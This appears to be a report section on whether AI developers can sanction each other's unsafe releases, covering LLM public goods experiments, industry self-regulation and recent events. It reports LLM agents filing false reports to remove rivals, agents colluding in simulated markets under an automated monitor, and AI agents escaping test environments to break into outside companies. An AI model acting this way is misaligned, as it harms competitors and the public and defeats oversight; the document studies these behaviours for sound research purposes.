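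The setting also encouraged unsafe play in ways that real AI development might not. A setback harmed only the player responsible for it, and no public or other company could object. The players were individuals, and the race lasted about ten rounds, so they had little time to build trust. The experiment is most useful as a warning that one unsafe move can set off another, even when both players would have done better by staying safe.

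### Public goods games with language models

Researchers also run these games with *language models*, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, in place of people. Simulated players cost little, and researchers can repeat a game many times with different rules. The models' behavior may also matter directly if companies use AI agents to monitor competitors or file complaints.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted Gürerk and colleagues' experiment for groups of seven agents, all running on the same model. Over 15 rounds, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without, decided how much to contribute, and could then punish or reward members of the group with sanctions. Punishing an agent cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, while rewarding an agent cost 1 and gave the target 1. Agents couldn't talk to each other or recognize one another from one round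 to the next.

An agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and spent nothing on punishment, and 40 if nobody contributed. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so if agents earn less in total than their contributions should have produced, the difference must come from punishment. The last column of the table estimates this loss.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Estimated loss to punishment per round |
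|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final periods | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 5.2 |
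| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 3.4 |

Each agent paid for its own sanctions, as people had, but agents on every model used rewards more than punishments. GPT-4o agents earned the most, about 48 tokens per round, and hardly punished. The o3-mini agents with high reasoning contributed almost as much but earned about 37, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

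The researchers conclude that *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, are worse at cooperating, but only some of their evidence supports this. Agents running on o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, often left the group that had sanctions, and referred openly to free-riding in their explanations. However, o3-mini agents with low or medium reasoning rarely free-rode and mostly contributed about half their tokens whatever happened. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run.

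The ratio of punishments to rewards is also a poor measure of second-order free-riding, because an agent that gives rewards is still spending to encourage cooperation. To find second-order free-riders, researchers would need to count the agents that contributed in the group with sanctions but spent nothing on punishments or rewards. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

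### Newer tests with and without punishment

More recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether punishment increases contributions among AI agents. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models with publicly available weights. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with the same token values and 1-to-3 punishment ratio as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

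Nine models produced enough data to compare games with and without punishment. In four of them, the option to punish significantly reduced contributions in the last round, by as much as 53% of an agent's tokens. Contributions generally fell more among models that spent more on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

The typical agent spent 2.5 tokens per round on punishment, which destroyed 10 tokens in total, while full cooperation would have added only 12. Agents on several of these models had ended up contributing nearly everything even without punishment, so there was little free-riding to correct. Among people, contributions usually decline over the game unless players can punish.

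*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its agents used punishment in every repeated run, and contributions in the last round were always higher than in games without punishment. After some initial punishment, agents kept contributing more even when no one was punished again. A credible threat should work this way, and it would leave second-order free-riders with very little to gain.

The disagreement may come from the models, the instructions or both. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested agents built on one family of models, Qwen 2.5, in a public goods game based on Herrmann and colleagues' experiment. Contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, whereas people's had declined. The agents also didn't contribute less in the last round, even when the instructions identified it. Teo concludes that the agents settle on a strategy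 when they recognize the type of game and don't revise it. Punishment can't deter an agent that doesn't change its behavior between rounds.

Small changes to the instructions can affect a language model's choices more than incentives do. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which a two-player game listed its two actions, one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Telling another model to reason step by step reduced its rate by 99 points. A developer's decision to punish might depend on how an adviser presents the choice, but not on which option is listed first.

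Agents may also repeat results from their training. Bin Tareaf tested this with a bargaining game in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. He changed the rules so that rejecting an offer always earned 40 points, meaning an agent should reject anything lower. Only one of the twelve models used the right cutoff. Another began to reject offers of about 30 or less, as people do in the ordinary game, but still accepted 33 and 37.

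Personality instructions directly affect whether language-model agents punish. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated Jordan and colleagues' experiment on whether punishing selfishness wins trust. Without instructions describing different personalities, every agent punished every time. There were no second-order free-riders, but only because the agents were effectively copies of one another. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave people and language models 60 decisions about whether to punish an unfair division of points, at a price that ranged from 0 to 9. Emotion influenced the models' decisions more than the price did, so the models would be poor stand-ins for a company weighing lost revenue.

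The choice of model can also determine whether a simulated company behaves safely. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presented 15 models with high-stakes versions of standard games. In 490 of these scenarios, each side gained by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action best for both sides in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. The results of an experiment that used either model to represent AI developers would reflect that model's training more than the developers' behavior.

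### False reports by AI agents

In the experiments so far, punishers give up something to punish. Reporting an offender to someone with authority may require giving up much less, but it creates another problem when the reporter competes with the accused. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated settings, where agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services or fished from a shared lake. The agents had rules to follow, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report anyone who broke them. Agents that the system removed earned nothing afterwards.

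Half the agents in each simulation complied with the rules, and the other half were more likely to break them. To produce the second kind, the researchers either trained a model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, further on bad advice and insecure code or instructed it to win at all costs. Some versions of the instructions also hinted at or openly recommended abusing the reporting system. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting eight times.

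At first, the system removed any agent as soon as someone reported it. In the social media and chatbot settings, agents trained on bad advice and code filed a much larger share of false reports than compliant agents, although their training had included nothing about reporting. Some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. The system removed compliant agents almost as fast as the others.

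The same type of agent mostly filed accurate reports in the fishing setting. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to the agents' interests. A selling agent gains when any competitor disappears, even one that follows the rules. On the lake, an agent that takes too many fish leaves fewer for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offender. When the researchers told agents to win at all costs, however, the agents filed many false reports on the lake too, and most were gone within three rounds.

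AI developers have both kinds of interest, since they depend on the same public trust but compete for customers. Which is stronger could depend on how much of the harm from an unsafe release falls on other developers and how many customers a developer would win by making a false report.

Simulations with 16, 32 and 64 agents in the social media and chatbot settings showed no clear difference in the rate of false reports. Agents trained on more of the bad advice and code filed more false reports. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports after the same kind of training.

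### Checking reports and keeping a record

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports:

- **Naive:** the system removes every reported agent.
- **Checked:** a small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and confirms or rejects the report.
- **Backfire:** the system checks the report and removes the reporter if it turns out to be false.
- **RepVote:** the system gives more weight to agents whose earlier reports were accurate, and checks an accusation only when the combined weight of the reports behind it is high enough.
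- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but a false report damages an agent's record more than an accurate one improves it, and each further false report does more damage than the last.

With *v* accurate reports and *f* false ones, an agent's reliability under RepVote is

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

An agent starts with a reliability of 0.67. After ten accurate and ten false reports, its reliability is still 0.52, so it can keep making false accusations as long as it mixes them with accurate ones. EscRepVote replaces the number of false reports, *f*, with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets the size of the penalty. If *k* is 3, the same agent's reliability falls to about 0.07, and its reports carry almost no weight.

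The researchers compared the systems by measuring how many rule-breakers each one removed for a given share of compliant agents removed by mistake. A score of 1 means the system did no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

| System | Social media, further training | Social media, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, further training | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishing, further training | Fishing, told to abuse reports |
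|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

Backfire worked best when agents abused the system openly, because it removed them as soon as a false report failed the check. But it also removed compliant agents that made an honest mistake. In one social media setting, when Backfire and EscRepVote removed the same share of rule-breakers, Backfire removed about twice as large a share of compliant agents. In the chatbot setting with further-trained agents, Backfire did worse than chance.

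EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and agent type the researchers tested. Their best system removed half as many compliant agents as the naive one while removing the same share of rule-breakers. These error rates depend on another language model's labels for which agents broke the rules. Those labels matched a more powerful model's for 81–89% of agents.

Six developers would have trouble using a system based on track records. Each might report only one or two competitors a year, which may be too few reports to distinguish an unreliable accuser from an honest one that made a mistake. A developer could also save its first false accusation for when it would matter most. Checking each report would help more, but the checker would need access to unreleased systems and enough independence for competitors to trust it.

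Reporting was free under the naive and checked systems, so these agents had no reason to leave it to others. The cost of reporting might discourage developers from making false reports, but it would also bring back second-order free-riding among honest developers. Backfire has a similar drawback, because a developer that fears a penalty for an honest mistake may wait for someone else to report.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), competitors had no role in enforcement. Two companies run by language models decided how much of each product to sell in simulated markets, and could raise prices by dividing the market between them. An automated controller looked for signs of such division in public market data and imposed penalties it had announced in advance.

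Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without the controller and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with it. A written instruction not to collude had no reliable effect on its own. The controller acted on its own evidence, so neither company had to pay to punish the other, and neither could profit from a false report. The researchers provided the controller and its authority, but developers would have to pay for such a body themselves or persuade a government to do so.

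## How firms in other industries have policed one another

American nuclear utilities have funded their own enforcement body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), for more than four decades. They founded it after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979. Ten years later the chemical industry founded a similar program with almost no penalties, which makes the two useful to compare. Medieval merchants and price-fixing cartels also punished rule-breakers in their own ranks, apparently with little help from a state.

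### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes INPO's founding chairman on the utilities' motive: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The operators also shared a financial risk, because the Price-Anderson Act requires the others to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that this financial risk is what prompted them to set up INPO.

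INPO sends its own staff into plants, along with employees on loan from other utilities. Between visits it monitors plant data, from the performance of individual components to a plant's power history over the month (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

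The penalties increase in steps. Chief executives hear the criticism in person, and INPO can then take its complaint to the company's board. Slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, list leadership changes and plant shutdowns as possible results. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them in its first 15 years. A plant's rating also affects how much it pays the industry's collective insurer.

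The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a working example of pooled enforcement because the utilities fund it jointly. A utility saves nothing by ignoring a competitor's bad plant, since it has already paid and INPO's staff do the punishing. The utilities also oversee INPO, yet they gave it the power to put pressure on any one of them, which the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls unusual. They may have done so because each of the 27 members could expect to gain more from discipline at the other 26 than it would lose from discipline at its own plants. Some members still challenged INPO in its first five years, but it emerged from a review by senior executives with more authority.

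The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has never had to rely on its members alone for enforcement. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown. Telling the regulator takes INPO little effort, and a utility can lose the use of a plant as a result. But INPO normally keeps its reports confidential, and managers would probably tell its inspectors less if they expected everything to reach the NRC.

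Some of the good conduct may not need enforcement. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. Utilities could also share methods fairly freely because regulation limited competition between them.

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors has joined INPO's program for suppliers. Others told Camacho they might join later. The NRC plans to reduce inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's own safety culture strong. If the NRC relies more on INPO while new companies stay outside it, those companies may face less scrutiny from both.

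### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt.

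The program prescribed actions but set no targets for results. Its pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so by King and Lenox's reading a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a company for breaking the code. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust rules were part of the reason for this leniency.

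King and Lenox studied toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from a bad reputation, were more likely to be members, but so were companies that polluted more than their peers. Membership may have given these polluters some protection from criticism.

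Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that test could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left after the program began. Neither test showed members improving faster. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member that did little could share the credit for other firms' reductions.

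Later studies found different effects depending on what they measured. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% between 1988 and 2001. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced accidents. The size of the reduction is uncertain, since one method put it at 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year and another at 0.66. Companies may have followed the safety codes more closely because they had more to gain from preventing accidents than from reducing pollution. An explosion damages the owner's plant and makes the news, while a gradual release of chemicals may do neither.

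Barnett and King measured how much 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 hurt other chemical companies. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The loss shrank because accidents at member companies, which had opened their plants to visitors and coordinated their response to emergencies, did less harm to other firms. Non-members benefited as much as members, so a company could be protected without joining.

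This success may have weakened enforcement, because companies have less reason to police one another when an accident at one no longer hurts the others. If a publicity campaign cut the harm to each competitor in the six-developer example from 4 to 0.5, a developer would no longer gain by spending 1 to prevent one later release, even though the public would be no safer.

From 2005, the association required members to have their headquarters and plants certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. According to the trade magazine Quality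 Digest, companies had to show that they conformed to a management-system standard. A plant could presumably do that without polluting less.

King's later verdict was more favorable. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the association had also introduced a system for disciplining companies that fell short, and that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the study he cites for the waste finding appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it can't show what certification achieved. He still considers a direct way to punish offenders the most important condition for success.

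### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily understate a sale and keep the difference. Greif, in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), argued that the law gave merchants limited protection, so they formed a coalition. Its members exchanged news in letters and refused to employ an agent who had cheated any of them.

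A boycott can give even merchants who were not cheated a reason to avoid hiring a capable agent who cheated others. Suppose an agent earns 10 per voyage and could steal 30 from a shipment. An agent in good standing expects four more voyages and would lose 40 by stealing, so he stays honest. An agent whom most merchants already refuse to hire expects only one more, so a merchant would have to pay him more than 30 for that voyage to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore avoids known cheats out of self-interest, and there is no second-order free-rider problem.

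Historians disagree about whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie argued in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of the cases offered as evidence shows that it did, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that less than 1% of the content of the surviving documents concerns legal activity, most of it unrelated to trade.

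Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* says that by 2009 his critics held that the traders had used both the courts and informal pressure between people who dealt with each other repeatedly. Both sides therefore accept that reputation mattered, but they disagree about whether merchants punished agents who had cheated somebody else, which is the part of the case that bears on second-order free-riding.

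Counting documents is unlikely to settle this. *The Maghribi traders*, Greif's longer reply, records Edwards and Ogilvie's objection that the sample is biased. Even a complete set of letters might rarely mention the courts if the threat of a lawsuit was enough to keep agents honest. The case shows how a boycott could sustain itself, but it is weak evidence that one did so without a state's help.

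### Price wars in cartels

Members of a cartel agree to keep prices high, and each can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. The usual punishment is a price war, which hurts everyone in the cartel.

Suppose six companies each earn 10 a month at an agreed price. A company that undercuts the others earns 25 in the month before they notice, and in the price war that follows, each company earns 2 a month. The cheat gains 15 and then loses 8 for each month of the war, so the war must last at least two months to deter cheating. A two-month war also costs each of the other five companies 16.

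None of the five companies can leave the price war to the others, because any company that kept its prices high would lose its customers. But all six would do better to end the price war immediately, so the threat does little to deter a cheat that expects them to do so.

Firms may also punish competitors by mistake, because a company whose sales fall may not know whether a competitor has cut its prices or demand is weak. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed that a cartel may have to start a price war after a bad month even if nobody cheated, since members could otherwise cheat and blame weak demand. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) found that freight rates under the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads in the 1880s, switched between periods of cooperation and price wars.

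The equivalent of a price war among AI developers would be to answer an unsafe release with more unsafe releases. Customers benefit from a cartel's price war while it lasts, but the public would bear part of the harm from the additional unsafe releases.

### Insurers as enforcers

An insurer can punish a customer without losing money, because a higher premium is income. It can also inspect customers, require precautions, or refuse coverage. But insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. They may not if insurers compete by charging too little.

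Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes that one specialized insurer cover the few largest AI developers against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, meaning that its customers own it. He doesn't expect developers to form one unless the law requires them to carry this insurance.

How a mutual sets its premiums matters as much as whether it exists. Suppose an unsafe release earns its developer 6 before premiums and has a 5% chance of causing damage of 240 that the mutual must cover, an expected loss of 12. If all six developers pay equal premiums, the unsafe one pays 2 and still gains 4. If it pays the full 12, it loses 6. The other five then save 2 each, so they have a reason to vote for charging it the full amount and to pay for inspections. This works only if the mutual can tell who is unsafe and at least one of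 its owners isn't planning an unsafe release.

### What the surviving cases leave out

The table compares the four cases. The column on the Maghribi traders follows Greif's account.

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | Maghribi traders | Railroad cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detected violations | INPO's staff and visiting peers | Each company assessed itself | Merchants, who shared news by letter | Each railroad, from traffic figures |
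| Who paid for the sanction | All members, in advance | Hardly anyone, as sanctions were so mild | Merchants who gave up an agent, at little loss | Every railroad |
| What the target lost | Standing, money and sometimes the use of a plant | Some standing among its peers | Future work | Profits during the price war |
| Why others didn't leave it to someone else | They had already paid | They largely did | A known cheat was a bad hire | Holding out meant losing customers |
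| Outside authority | A regulator that could close plants | None behind the code, and antitrust law limited penalties | Disputed | None enforcing the agreement |

The comparison suggests that enforcement lasts when members fund it in advance or when each member benefits from taking part. But four cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, especially since INPO had nearly all the favorable ones. INPO's record is also hard to judge, because serious nuclear accidents are rare and nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

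Researchers have also mostly studied industries that organized. Nash notes that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only where the public thought an industry lacked self-control, could not be trusted or was inherently unsafe. Industries that faced a similar problem and did nothing left no codes or inspection reports to study, and some attempts at enforcement must have collapsed before anyone recorded them. The known cases therefore probably make lasting enforcement look more common than it is.

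Barnett and King also warn against inferring from an institution's existence that it must solve the problem it appears designed for. They avoided this mistake by measuring how much accidents harmed other companies before and after Responsible Care. But without the studies of emissions, people could easily have taken the program's effect on share prices as proof that it made the industry cleaner.

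### How AI developers compare

AI developers share a reputation, as chemical companies and nuclear operators do, and Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry. But no law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators, and a shared reputation alone may not motivate them enough to police one another. Even after Bhopal, a typical chemical accident took only about 1% off the value of other chemical companies. A developer might accept a loss of that size for the chance to win a competitor's customers.

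Six AI developers should find it easier to watch one another than the 27 members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) do, and much easier than the roughly 180 members of the chemical association. But even a small group that agrees on rules can face new companies that never signed them, as INPO does now. This could be a bigger problem in AI, because a new developer doesn't have to build a power station before entering the market.

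Detection looks harder for AI. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies only because the law requires those companies to report toxic emissions, and they point out that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. Anyone with access to a released AI system can test it, but outsiders can't easily see which tests its developer skipped. Employees on loan from competitors could find out, as they do at nuclear plants, but they would also see the developer's research, and AI developers compete much more directly than utilities did when INPO began.

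Expulsion would hurt an AI developer only if membership gave it something it needed. A reactor operator without INPO's approval may have trouble getting insurance at a reasonable price, or at all. A chemical company that left its association lost little protection from other companies' accidents, since non-members had as much as members. An AI safety body would therefore need insurers or large customers to insist on membership. Trout's proposal would provide such an insurer, but only if the insurer could refuse cover and the law barred developers from operating uninsured.

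The regulator's role may be the hardest feature to copy. The NRC can close a plant, so plants take INPO's warnings seriously even when INPO doesn't mention the regulator. King and Lenox suspect that such sanctions have to come from well-informed outsiders, because an industry association has limited power to punish and its members might use that power against competitors. A body run by AI developers could also pass its findings to the government, but this would worry an unsafe developer only if the government could stop the release.

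## What AI developers have done about each other's unsafe releases

AI developers have criticized one another's releases, tested one another's models and stopped supplying one another. To judge whether any of this amounts to an effective sanction, it helps to ask whether the conduct was an unsafe release, whether the objector was a peer (another developer at or near the frontier), whether the objector suffered a real loss by acting, and whether the target changed course. None of the cases below, which date from 2025 and 2026, meets all four criteria. But a confidential complaint or a quiet refusal to collaborate would leave no public record, so there may have been sanctions that outsiders don't know about.

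### Criticism from competitors' staff

In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing a report on its safety testing. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible," and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. The missing report doesn't prove that the model lacked safeguards.

They posted their criticism on social media as individuals, so their employers gave up almost nothing. That August, xAI published a model card, which describes a model's testing and safeguards. By then the company had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so it's unclear how much the criticism contributed.

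Criticism can be an effective sanction if customers or regulators act on it, but a few posts alone are unlikely to outweigh what a developer gains from an unsafe release.

### Testing and sharing information

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models in 2025 and published the results. The tests took staff time and computing power, but neither company was responding to an unsafe release. Each agreed to be tested in exchange for testing the other. A developer that expects to do badly can decline, so these exchanges may miss the developers that most need testing.

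The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing safety information among its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how it works are public. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) isn't a member, and neither are any startups. The Forum therefore can't threaten to expel SpaceXAI, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized in 2025.

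The members do share a grievance against some outsiders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese developers had used deception to gain access to their models and had carried out *distillation* on an industrial scale, training new models on the outputs of the originals. Developers often release these copies as *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter, and the original safeguards don't reliably carry over. The American companies are therefore objecting partly to unsafe releases and partly to the loss of their technical lead. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that this lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation.

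Yet Meserole also said that members were cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security attributes this mainly to fear of antitrust law. Its authors have an interest in that explanation because their organization advised the sponsors of a bill that would relax the law. But they accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

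Each company can block suspicious accounts by itself, but a developer that loses access to one model can copy another of similar quality. Every supplier of a comparable model therefore has to block that developer, unlike in a volunteer's dilemma, where one sanction is enough.

### Withdrawals of access

Developers have been willing to give up revenue by cutting each other off, but for commercial reasons. OpenAI's notice to Cursor in August 2026 came after SpaceX bought the company, and OpenAI did not ask SpaceX to make any model safer. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its Claude models amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, another coding tool.

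That August, Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. It said it would still allow OpenAI to use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Without that exception, OpenAI would have found it harder to find faults in Claude. If a developer withdraws access as a sanction and the target responds by doing the same, the developer might also lose some opportunities to test the target's models.

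These cases show that developers can already impose real losses on one another. They provide less evidence about whether a developer would do so when the only benefit was greater safety.

### After the intrusions of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on July 21. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

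Neither developer had made an unsafe release in the usual sense, because the failures happened during testing and one of OpenAI's models was an unreleased prototype. But the failures harmed outsiders, as an unsafe release would, so the episode gives some idea of how other developers might respond to one.

In the most prominent response from a peer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new rules in a September 12 essay that called on developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that he cited the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. His proposals would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, and they did not single out OpenAI for a penalty. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that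 the three companies had been holding safety talks for several weeks.

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some training, slowed its wider development work and paused work on its next model, Astra. But it had identified its own agents as the cause and had its own reasons to act, so this isn't evidence that pressure from competitors worked.

Anthropic was also poorly placed to punish OpenAI, because penalizing it for the intrusion at Hugging Face would have invited the same penalty for Anthropic's own three intrusions. In the models, enforcers are safe apart from occasional mistakes. But if every leading developer has had a recent failure, each may prefer common rules to a sanction that others could soon use against it.

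The table applies the four questions to these cases.

| Case | Was the conduct an unsafe release? | Was the objector a peer? | Did it bear a real cost? | Did the target change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of Grok 4, 2025 | Allegedly | Its employees were | No | It published a model card, for unclear reasons |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests, 2025 | No, both agreed to routine tests | Yes | Staff time and computing power | Neither demanded a change |
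| Objections to distillation, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Little | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's notice to Cursor, 2026 | No | Yes | Some revenue | OpenAI made no safety demand |
| Response to the intrusions, 2026 | No, the failures occurred in testing | Yes | No | OpenAI slowed down after its own findings |

### Policies that answer in kind

Some developers have reserved the right to lower their own safeguards in response to a competitor. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

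Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. The company reasoned that if a competitor had already created a serious risk, lowering Anthropic's own safeguards would add little to it. Anthropic also promised that in that case it would press the American government to regulate. That promise is closer to a sanction, because lobbying takes money and effort, but regulation would restrict Anthropic too.

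A developer that lowers its own safeguards in response to an unsafe release is copying its competitor, not sanctioning it, because using one of these clauses saves the developer time and money instead of requiring it to give something up. The public and the competitors that kept their safeguards bear part of the added risk.

The threat of such responses could still deter an unsafe release, since two of them would make the release unprofitable in the six-developer example. But OpenAI's conditions weaken the threat, because an adjustment that adds little risk also does little damage to the offender.

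In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition depends on how close competitors are, not on how they behave, so a competitor just behind Anthropic would remove its obligation to pause whether that competitor was careful or reckless.

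Anthropic's old pledge wasn't a sanction either, because a pause would have given competitors time to catch up. The change to the pledge is what race models would predict, since in them a developer that is safe while its competitor is unsafe loses almost everything. The change also means competitors can count less on Anthropic's restraint when deciding whether to hold back themselves.

### Matching a competitor's precautions

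Developers have also responded to one another's precautions. The first step in Amodei's September proposal was to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether a company followed its own safety procedures and report incidents as they happened. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

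This is conditional cooperation, like the pledge model in which each developer is safe only if the other signs. The arrangement can begin without any punishment. Embedded evaluators could also help later enforcement, because they would see which tests a company had skipped. But neither promise includes a penalty for a company that restricts its evaluators or sends them away. If OpenAI responded by removing its own evaluators, it would again be matching the other company's behavior.

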